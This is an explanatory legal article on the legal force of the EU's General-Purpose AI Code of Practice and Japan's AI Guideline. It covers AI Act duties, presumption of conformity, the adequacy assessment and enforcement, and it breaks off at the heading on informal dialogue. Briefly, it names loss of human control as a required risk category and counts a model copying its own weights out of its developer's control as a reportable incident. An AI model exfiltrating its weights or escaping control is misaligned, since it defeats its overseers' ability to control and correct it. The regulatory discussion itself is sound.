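# The Legal Force of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and of Japan's AI Guidelines

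## What are the two instruments, and what does legal force mean?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies that supply general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under EU law. Its nearest Japanese counterpart is a guideline on appropriate AI research, development and use (the Japanese Guideline), which Japan's government adopted in December 2025. Both texts are voluntary, and both have a basis in statute. The Code rests on Article 56 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, and the Japanese Guideline rests on Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act of 2025. A statutory basis does not necessarily make a text binding, though companies that ignore a voluntary text may still face consequences.

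### Who wrote the texts, and for whom

The Code is for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the AI Act defines both terms. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The language model behind a chatbot is an example, but the chatbot itself is an AI system, for which the Act has other rules. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before any release. The Commission's guidelines add a threshold of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

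A provider is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, free or for a charge. It can be based anywhere, including California or Tokyo. In a *General FAQ*, the European Commission counts companies outside the EU as providers if they make a model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model).

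Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, must encourage and facilitate codes of practice and may invite providers to help draw them up. The Commission must then assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. In August 2025 the Commission and the Board found that the Code covers these duties, a finding known as the adequacy assessment.

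The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, a small group of the most capable models, which carry extra duties under the Act. A provider that has signed the Code, or one of its chapters, is a signatory. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

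Japan's government wrote its text itself, through the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs and which includes every other cabinet minister. The Headquarters adopted the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) on 19 December 2025 to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts". The Guideline's intended audience is far wider than the Code's and includes national and local government, research institutes, ordinary citizens, and any business, in Japan or overseas, that develops, provides or uses AI. For example, the Guideline covers a company that only uses a chatbot in its customer service, while the Code does not.

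A second Japanese document, the AI Guidelines for Business, has a confusingly similar name. It gives more detailed advice, with separate guidance for developers, providers and business users. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as nonbinding and dates the current version, 1.2, to 31 March 2026. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued it in 2024, as The Japan News reported in *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026). That was a year before the AI Promotion Act existed, and the document does not itself rest on the Act's Article 13.

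### From the AI Act to the amendment outline

The two legal systems changed at about the same time, and some of the confusion about them comes from descriptions that are now out of date.

- **13 June 2024.** The European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed the AI Act, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.
- **28 May 2025.** Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, by the dates in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a summary for a government panel.
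- **10 July 2025.** The Commission published the Code.
- **1 August 2025.** The Commission and the AI Board completed the adequacy assessment, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.
- **2 August 2025.** The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply. The article on fines for those providers did not, as the text of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu makes clear. For models already on the market before that day, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, Latham & Watkins noted.
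- **19 December 2025.** The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the Japanese Guideline.
- **8 July 2026.** The EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 56 is among the articles whose wording changed, so older copies of the Act are no longer reliable on codes of practice.
- **14 July 2026.** Japan's cabinet adopted the second phase of its AI Basic Plan, with a commitment to keep the AI Promotion Act and related rules under constant review, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026).
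- **2 August 2026.** The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines became possible on the same day.
- **27 November 2026.** A Japanese government panel presented the outline of a bill to strengthen the state's authority under the AI Promotion Act and add penalties, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The outline is not law. The government plans to hold a public consultation and to send a bill to the Diet in its ordinary session of 2027, according to press reports that Infobae summarised in *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

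### Binding law, soft law and what lies between

Binding law imposes duties on some class of people, whether or not they agree. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", in the closing words that Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* (2024). It therefore binds companies without any national parliament passing its own law. A penalty usually backs a legal duty, but a duty can be binding without one. From August 2025 to August 2026, the new duties already bound providers bringing out new models, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them.

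Soft law means written rules of conduct, such as codes, guidelines and recommendations, that create no legal duty for the people they are meant to guide. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observes that AI regulation around the world mostly consists of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and that the EU chose binding rules instead. This is true of the AI Act, but the Code is soft law within that binding regime. Japan also combines the two. One Asia Lawyers describe a basic statute with soft law covering what it leaves out, and warn companies not to conclude that they need do nothing because hard law is lacking.

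In EU product regulation, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that one of the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. The Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Since 1985, the European Ombudsman explains, EU product laws that rely on these standards have stated only the "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to the standards.

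A company that meets such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Normally the burden of proof is on the company, which has to be able to show that its product satisfies the law. With the presumption, public authorities have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* on standardisation. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers three of a law's five requirements, the company still has to show that it meets the other two.

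Article 2 of Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, defines administrative guidance as guidance, recommendations or advice by which a public body seeks some action from specified persons without using its power to impose legal obligations. Under Article 32, the result depends solely on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials must not treat people worse for declining. The Japanese Guideline does not fit this definition well because it is meant for the whole of society, not specified persons. A ministry's request that one named developer change its safety testing would fit.

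### A basis in statute can leave companies free

A statute can provide for a text without requiring anyone to follow it. Article 13 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, in the English version of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), is a single sentence under which "the national government is to establish guidelines" in line with international norms. The government completed this task by adopting the guideline. Whether a company must then do anything depends on other provisions. Similarly, Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage the drafting of codes and the Commission to assess them, but only invites providers to sign.

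Words like "require" and "obligation" are an unreliable guide to the legal force of such texts. In February 2026 The Japan News wrote that draft revisions to the AI Guidelines for Business "require" companies to set up certain systems, but the same article noted that the guidelines are not binding and carry no penalties. Latham & Watkins wrote that the Code "imposes extensive obligations", and a few paragraphs later that it is not legally binding. The statements in each pair are consistent if "require" and "obligations" describe what a company has to do to follow the text, but they mislead readers who take these words to describe legal duties.

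The Code is voluntary in the sense that providers can choose how to show compliance with the AI Act, but they must comply whether or not they sign. The Code does not create legally binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss point out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*; it is guidance on meeting obligations that providers already have under the Act. For example, xAI left out the transparency and copyright chapters, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the duties on those subjects through "alternative adequate means", the European Commission states. The Act uses this phrase for what a provider must show if it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard.

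### Four tests of legal force

It follows that "Is it binding?" is too coarse a question for either instrument. Four narrower ones do better.

1. **Does a binding duty lie behind the text?** The place to look is the statute. Some provision must require something of the developer itself, and in terms definite enough for an authority or a court to tell whether the developer has done it.
2. **What changes in law for someone who follows it?** Possibly nothing. Following a text may also give a company an accepted way of showing compliance, or a presumption that shifts the burden of proof, or complete protection from penalties. These are different advantages, and in a dispute with a regulator the difference could decide the outcome.
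3. **What changes for someone who does not?** A penalty for departing from the text is one thing and a penalty for breaching a duty behind it is another. A company that goes its own way might face neither, and still have more explaining to do. Bad publicity is a real cost, but it is not a legal one.
4. **Who can compel an answer?** An authority that can only ask questions depends on the company's goodwill even to find out what happened. One that can demand documents, and punish a refusal, does not.

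Some of the answers may suggest legal force while others do not. A harmonised standard for toys, for example, has a binding duty behind it because it translates the requirements of safety law into technical terms. A manufacturer that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity. Ignoring the standard breaks no law, but the manufacturer then has to prove the toy safe in some other way. The authorities that enforce the safety law can compel answers, but the standards body that wrote the standard cannot.

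## Which duties bind a model provider in the EU whether or not it signs the Code?

Article 53(1) of the AI Act places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55(1) adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk. These duties bind providers whether or not they sign the Code. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 52 requires providers of the largest models to notify the Commission.

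The 2026 Omnibus did not change these duties. In the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks amended passages in the text as of 27 July 2026, shows none. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose models.

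### Which models and companies are covered

The threshold of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The guidelines' criteria also include the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The figure is roughly the computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on a large amount of data. The Commission chose computing as the measure because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for capability. Around the time the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this level and another 126 that might reach it, according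 to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The 10^23 threshold is only indicative. The Commission would not count a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech as general-purpose, because it does one narrow task. An unusually versatile model below the threshold could count. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

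The Act itself sets the compute figure for systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. This presumption is separate from the presumption of conformity, and it works against the provider.

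A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results, but it must produce the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must go on assessing and mitigating. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

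The 10^25 figure may change, since the Act lets the Commission adjust it without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The figure was still 10^25 at the end of July, as shown in the marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

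Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that they will reach it. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. The notification can therefore be due before the model is finished.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which excludes most fine-tuning. Above that level, the company's Article 53 duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company also takes on the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

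### What every provider must do

Article 53(1) first requires providers to prepare two sets of documents. One is technical documentation for the authorities, covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

The other set is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems, such as a software firm that adds a language model to a customer-service tool. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enough information to meet their own duties under the Act. It includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the technical requirements for integrating it. The European Commission explains that the provider must offer this information without waiting for a request.

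A provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect any "reservation of rights", which is a rightsholder's opt-out from text and data mining. Without an opt-out, EU law generally allows companies to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model.

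Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. According to the European Commission, this is because releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider dealt with copyright.

This relief applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights (the model's learned parameters), the architecture and information on usage. Licences that limit use to research, or require extra permission above a certain number of users, do not qualify. Providers also lose the relief if they make money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on their own website and showing paid advertisements there. Models with systemic risk get no relief, even if they meet these conditions.

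### Providers outside the EU

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market there. Open-source providers are exempt under the same conditions as above.

The representative must verify that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled its duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and give it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

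A developer in Tokyo can fall under these rules even if it has no European customers. If it supplies a model to another Japanese company, which builds the model into an app and launches the app in the EU, the Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market and the developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU. If the app company still launches the app there, that company counts as the provider of the model.

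### What Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk have the following additional duties:

- **Model evaluation.** They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
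- **Incident reporting.** They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, for instance against theft of the weights.

The Commission reads the duty to assess and mitigate risk as continuous, from the start of the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general capabilities, until the model is no longer in use. Testing a model only once, just before release, therefore does not meet the duty.

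Some of the duties are easy to check, such as appointing a representative. Others require judgement, such as ensuring "adequate" cybersecurity and mitigating risks far enough. The term "serious incident" also needed interpretation, because the Act defines it for AI systems but not for models. The European Commission applies that definition to models too, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

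### A new release can be an old model

Providers must comply from 2 August 2025 for new models, and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Omnibus did not change these dates.

A release date alone is weak evidence that a particular model must already comply, because the European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, including later versions under new names. If a company placed a model on the EU market in June 2025 and released a much better version built on the same run in December 2026, the new version would still have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts this consequence, and notes that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process.

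### How the Code's chapters map onto the duties

| Duty | Provision | Where the Code covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Article 53(1)(a) | Transparency chapter |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Article 53(1)(b) | Transparency chapter |
| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright chapter |
| Public summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Separate Commission template |
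| Model evaluation | Article 55(1)(a) | Safety and security chapter |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk | Article 55(1)(b) | Safety and security chapter |
| Serious-incident reporting | Article 55(1)(c) | Safety and security chapter |
| Cybersecurity | Article 55(1)(d) | Safety and security chapter |

The duties to notify the Commission and to appoint a representative are in other articles, and signing the Code does not fulfil them.

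Systemic risk assessment shows how much the Code adds. The Act covers it in one sentence, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The Code's safety and security chapter turns this into a procedure. A signatory writes a framework setting out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it would find unacceptable. For each model it then identifies the relevant risks, which always include loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It analyses each risk using model evaluations and other evidence, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the criteria in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. It reports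 all this to the AI Office in a document about the model.

The Act requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the chapter also sets deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health.

The other two chapters are shorter. The transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, which collects the required information in one place. For example, the Act requires providers to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. According to the European Commission, a signatory that does not know the figure for training commits to estimating it. If the signatory lacks critical information about the computing or hardware, it records what is missing, and the AI Office makes its own estimate.

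Under the copyright chapter, signatories commit, among other things, not to bypass paywalls when collecting web data, to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints, and to follow robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated crawlers should not access.

### The training-content summary is separate

A provider that signs the Code must still publish a summary of its training content. Article 53(1)(d) requires the summary to follow a template from the AI Office. The Commission had published this template as a separate document by the time the duties began to apply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

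In the template, providers give general information about the model and its training data, then describe the main sources by type, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped web content, user data and synthetic data. For scraped content, they list the domains they took the most material from, but need not list individual works. They also describe how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

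The duty to publish a summary of training content is easy to overlook because the adequacy assessment found that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A company could sign all three chapters of the Code, follow them fully and still breach the Act by not publishing the summary.

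## Does following the EU Code create a presumption of compliance?

Following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, though a provider can use the Code to show that it complies. Under the Act, the presumption of conformity comes from following harmonised standards, which do not yet exist for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council confirmed this in July 2026 in a recital of the Digital Omnibus on AI (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles). Some descriptions of the Code written before then treat it like a harmonised standard.

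### What Articles 53(4) and 55(2) provide

The Code gets its legal effect from two almost identical paragraphs of the Act. Article 53(4) covers the duties of every provider, and Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Each paragraph has one sentence on codes, one on standards and one on providers that follow neither.

Under the sentence on codes, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The word "may" leaves the choice to the provider. Relying on a code must give the provider some benefit, or the sentence would be pointless. The natural reading is that the Commission must accept a signatory's use of the Code as a method of showing compliance, even if it would have preferred another method. The provider must still demonstrate that it complies.

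Under the sentence on standards, by contrast, compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" to the extent that the standard covers the duties. If the legislature had wanted codes to have the same effect, it could have used the same words one sentence earlier. Article 40, quoted in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, supports this reading. It provides that general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the duties those standards cover, once the Official Journal has published the references, but it does not mention codes of practice.

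The remaining sentence covers providers that "do not adhere to" an approved code "or do not comply with" a harmonised standard. They must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The "or" is careless drafting, because taken literally it would require alternative means from every signatory, as no harmonised standard exists. The sentence only makes sense if it applies to providers who do neither, and the Commission applies it that way.

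It is also unclear whether "adhere" means signing the Code or acting on it. The European Commission seems to want both, since it says providers who sign the Code can show compliance by adhering to it. A provider that carried out every measure without signing would therefore be showing compliance by alternative means, although its explanation should be easy to write. According to the Commission, a signatory that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the Code to show compliance with the duties in that chapter.

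Recital 117 of the Act makes the same distinction between codes and standards. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* reproduces the text, under which codes should be "a central tool" for compliance and providers should be able to rely on them. The recital mentions the presumption of conformity only in connection with harmonised standards. It also requires the AI Office to have first found the standard suitable to cover the relevant duties, a condition that the articles lack. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding.

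EU data protection law has a similar arrangement. Article 24(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use adherence to an approved code of conduct "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance". The AI Act's phrase "rely on" sounds somewhat stronger, but under both laws the regulator still decides whether the company complies.

### Why some commentators describe a presumption

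Law firms have mostly been cautious about the Code. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* advises that the Code does not provide legal certainty, because following it is voluntary and is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's objectives include the same caveat. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, is similarly cautious, saying that providers can implement the Code's measures to "help demonstrate compliance".

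However, Crowell & Moring's "not conclusive evidence" caveat does not rule out a presumption of conformity, which is not conclusive either because an authority can rebut it. The difference in wording between the sentence on codes and the sentence on standards is a better argument against a presumption.

Other descriptions come close to a presumption without using the term. According to a Wikipedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements. Some of the European Commission's statements support this reading. It tells signatories that they will have "more legal certainty" than if they proved compliance by other methods, and it focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. In its Q&A on the Code, it also promised that until August 2026 it would not reproach signatories that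 had not yet implemented every commitment. Because only the Commission enforces these duties, a company may feel that it effectively has a presumption of compliance if the Commission treats followers of the Code as compliant.

The two readings differ over what a presumption is. A legal presumption binds the regulator and the courts, so a company can invoke it against the Commission. An enforcement policy is the Commission's choice about what to investigate first. The Commission can revise that policy or examine a particular case more closely, and the company cannot then insist that the Commission disprove its compliance. The claim that regulators "will assume" compliance is a fair guess at how a routine case might go, but it is wrong as a statement of law.

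Following the Code almost certainly does not create a presumption of compliance. In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also confirm that providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed an adequacy assessment. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2), as Article 54(2) concerns authorised representatives.) A recital cannot override an article, but this one is consistent with the articles. The Court of Justice could in principle disagree, but it would have to find a presumption that the text does not mention and the legislature has denied.

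### What the adequacy assessment decided

The idea that following the Code is enough probably also comes from the adequacy assessment. When the Code came out, Article 56(6) required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish the result. The Commission gave its assessment in Opinion C(2025) 5361 of 1 August 2025.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission concluded in that Opinion that the Code meets the adequacy requirements of Article 56(6) and contributes to the proper application of the Act. It noted that the Board would assess the Code separately, and that the Code would still be monitored, evaluated and possibly adapted. The Board also found the Code adequate. The Commission now sums up the two findings by calling the Code "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance.

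The Commission and the Board assessed whether the Code's measures, taken together, dealt with the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They did not examine how any company carries out those measures. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Code "meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55". This is easy to misread, because only a provider can meet or breach those requirements.

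Under the Omnibus, the Commission must now assess whether adherence to the Article 50(7) codes, which deal with marking and labelling AI-generated content, "is adequate to ensure compliance" with the relevant duties. The test for the general-purpose Code, in Article 56(6), is less demanding on its face, because the Commission assesses only whether the Code covers the duties. A code could include a measure on a duty yet leave a provider enough discretion to carry out the measure badly. The legislature may not have intended the two tests to differ, and recital 41 denies a presumption to both kinds of code.

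Neither assessment binds the EU courts. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, opinions have no binding force, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what Articles 53 and 55 require. The European Commission accepts that the same is true of its own guidelines on general-purpose models. If the Court found that the Act requires more than the Code, the Act would prevail.

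The Opinion does not formally bind the Commission either, but EU courts expect the Commission to treat like cases alike and to give reasons when it departs from a policy it has published. A signatory might also invoke the principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who relied on precise assurances from an EU institution. That argument looks weaker, because a general finding about the Code is not an assurance that a particular company complies. The finding might be more useful as evidence that the company had not been negligent.

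The finding could also change. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, and the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt an implementing act (a binding measure for carrying out a law) that sets common rules for implementing the duties. The Omnibus left this power in place.

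### General validity, a power that no longer exists

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". A committee of member-state representatives would first have voted on the draft act.

The Act never defined general validity, and it was unclear what that status would have changed. The phrase also appears in the GDPR, where national authorities approve codes of conduct and the Commission can then declare some of them valid across the EU. Extending a code's validity in this way makes less sense for general-purpose models, because the AI Office already supervises their providers for the whole EU. General validity might have been little more than a formal endorsement that left the Code as one way among others to show compliance.

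A bolder reading was that general validity would have made the Code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for providers that had not signed it. This would have made a voluntary text close to binding. This reading is hard to reconcile with Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which let providers use alternative adequate means, or with recital 117, which lets them choose not to rely on codes. General validity would not have created a presumption of conformity on either reading, because the Act did not attach one to it.

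The Commission does not appear to have ever used its power to approve the Code by implementing act, and it can no longer do so. The Omnibus replaced Article 56(6) with a version that omits this power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned in recital 41 that such approval was "not strictly necessary" for codes with such limited legal effect. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

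The new paragraph also made the Commission the sole assessor, with the Board now in an advisory role. The Omnibus has no transitional rule for codes that had already been assessed, but nothing in it suggests that the findings of August 2025 have lapsed.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code after the amendment. This is best read as a code that has been "assessed as adequate", the phrase used in Recital 41, since the Act no longer provides for any other kind of approval. Before the Omnibus, one could argue that only an implementing act counted as approval, so the Code was never approved and even signatories had to demonstrate alternative adequate means. The European Commission took the position that providers could rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate, and Recital 41 now supports that position.

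Some official texts still mention general validity. The Omnibus amended the AI Act's articles but not its recitals, so recital 117 still describes the old power. The Portuguese government's page *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* also lists general validity among the measures the Commission may adopt.

### Who has to prove what

The practical difference between a standard, the Code and alternative means lies mainly in how much the provider has to show.

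| What the provider follows | What the provider has to show | What the Commission has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | That it meets the standard | Whether there is enough evidence to rebut the presumption |
| The Code | That it does what the Code sets out | Whether this satisfies the Act in the particular case |
| Alternative adequate means | What it does instead, and why this is enough | Whether the chosen means are adequate and the provider applies them properly |

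Providers of models with systemic risk must protect them against theft. If a harmonised standard covered this duty, a provider that met it could show its test results, and the Commission would then need evidence that the protection was inadequate despite the standard. A signatory of the Code can show that it has implemented the security measures in the safety and security chapter. It does not have to argue from first principles that these are the right kind of measures, because the Commission has already accepted the Code as covering the duty. But the Commission can still ask whether the protection is adequate for the signatory's particular model, and the signatory cannot answer that the law presumes it is.

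A provider that uses means other than the Code must make the full case for its compliance itself. The European Commission expects it to report its measures and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with those in the Code. The Code can thus serve as a benchmark even for companies that have rejected it. However, a gap does not prove a breach, because the Act requires only that the provider's means be adequate.

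The differences narrow if the Commission wants to impose a fine, because it must then find that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, however the provider chose to show compliance. A presumption of conformity would make that finding harder, but not impossible.

Because the duties come from the Act, the Commission can find that a signatory has breached the Act even if the signatory followed the Code in full. This is clearest for duties the Code does not cover, such as publishing the summary of training content.

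A signatory could also follow the Code and still breach the Act if the Act's requirements changed before the Code was updated. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the minimum contents of the two sets of documents that providers must prepare, and Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend both annexes as the technology develops. If the Commission added an item to Annex XI before the Code's Model Documentation Form was updated, a signatory that fully completed the old form would have followed the transparency chapter, but its documentation would lack something the Act requires.

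The hardest cases would involve duties that call for judgement, such as mitigating systemic risk. A signatory might complete every step of the Code's procedure and still reach a conclusion about a dangerous capability that the Commission considers plainly wrong. The Commission might reply that a provider with such a poor risk assessment had not really followed the Code, which would let it avoid criticising its own finding that the Code is adequate. If it accepted that the signatory had followed the Code, it would have to explain why following a text that covers the duty was not enough. The Commission could legally bring such a case, but it would probably rather not.

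### Harmonised standards for general-purpose models are not close

The Code is meant to be a stopgap, since providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. As of December 2026, no such standard exists for general-purpose models. A technical standard can become a harmonised one only if the Commission has requested it, and there is no sign that the Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write one for these models. Article 40 provides for requests covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk AI systems.

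Experience with high-risk systems suggests the wait could be long. The Commission requested standards for these systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards were so late that the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. That requirement covers only the chapter on high-risk systems.

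Standard Intelligence's *Harmonised standards* lists several international standards as relevant to AI, including ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. A provider may use them as part of its evidence of compliance, but they are not harmonised standards, so a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

The Act's only other way to create a presumption is Article 41, which lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" for general-purpose models, technical rules that it writes itself. A provider that met them would get the same presumption as with a harmonised standard. But the Commission can use this power only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsatisfactory. As long as it has made no such request for general-purpose models,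 this presumption is unavailable too.

If a harmonised standard is published, it may cover only some of the duties. Read literally, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) might end reliance on the Code as soon as any such standard is published. After a standard on cybersecurity alone, signatories could then no longer rely on the Code for risk assessment and incident reporting, even though no standard covered those duties. It makes more sense to apply this limit to each duty separately, because standards create a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Signatories could then still rely on the Code for everything except cybersecurity.

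## How does the Commission enforce the duties behind the Code?

The Commission alone enforces the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and its AI Office does the day-to-day work. The Commission can talk to a provider informally, request information, evaluate the model, request corrective measures (including withdrawal from the market) and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. By early December 2026 it had sent several rounds of information requests, but there was no public sign that it had opened formal proceedings or fined anyone.

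### Informal dialogue

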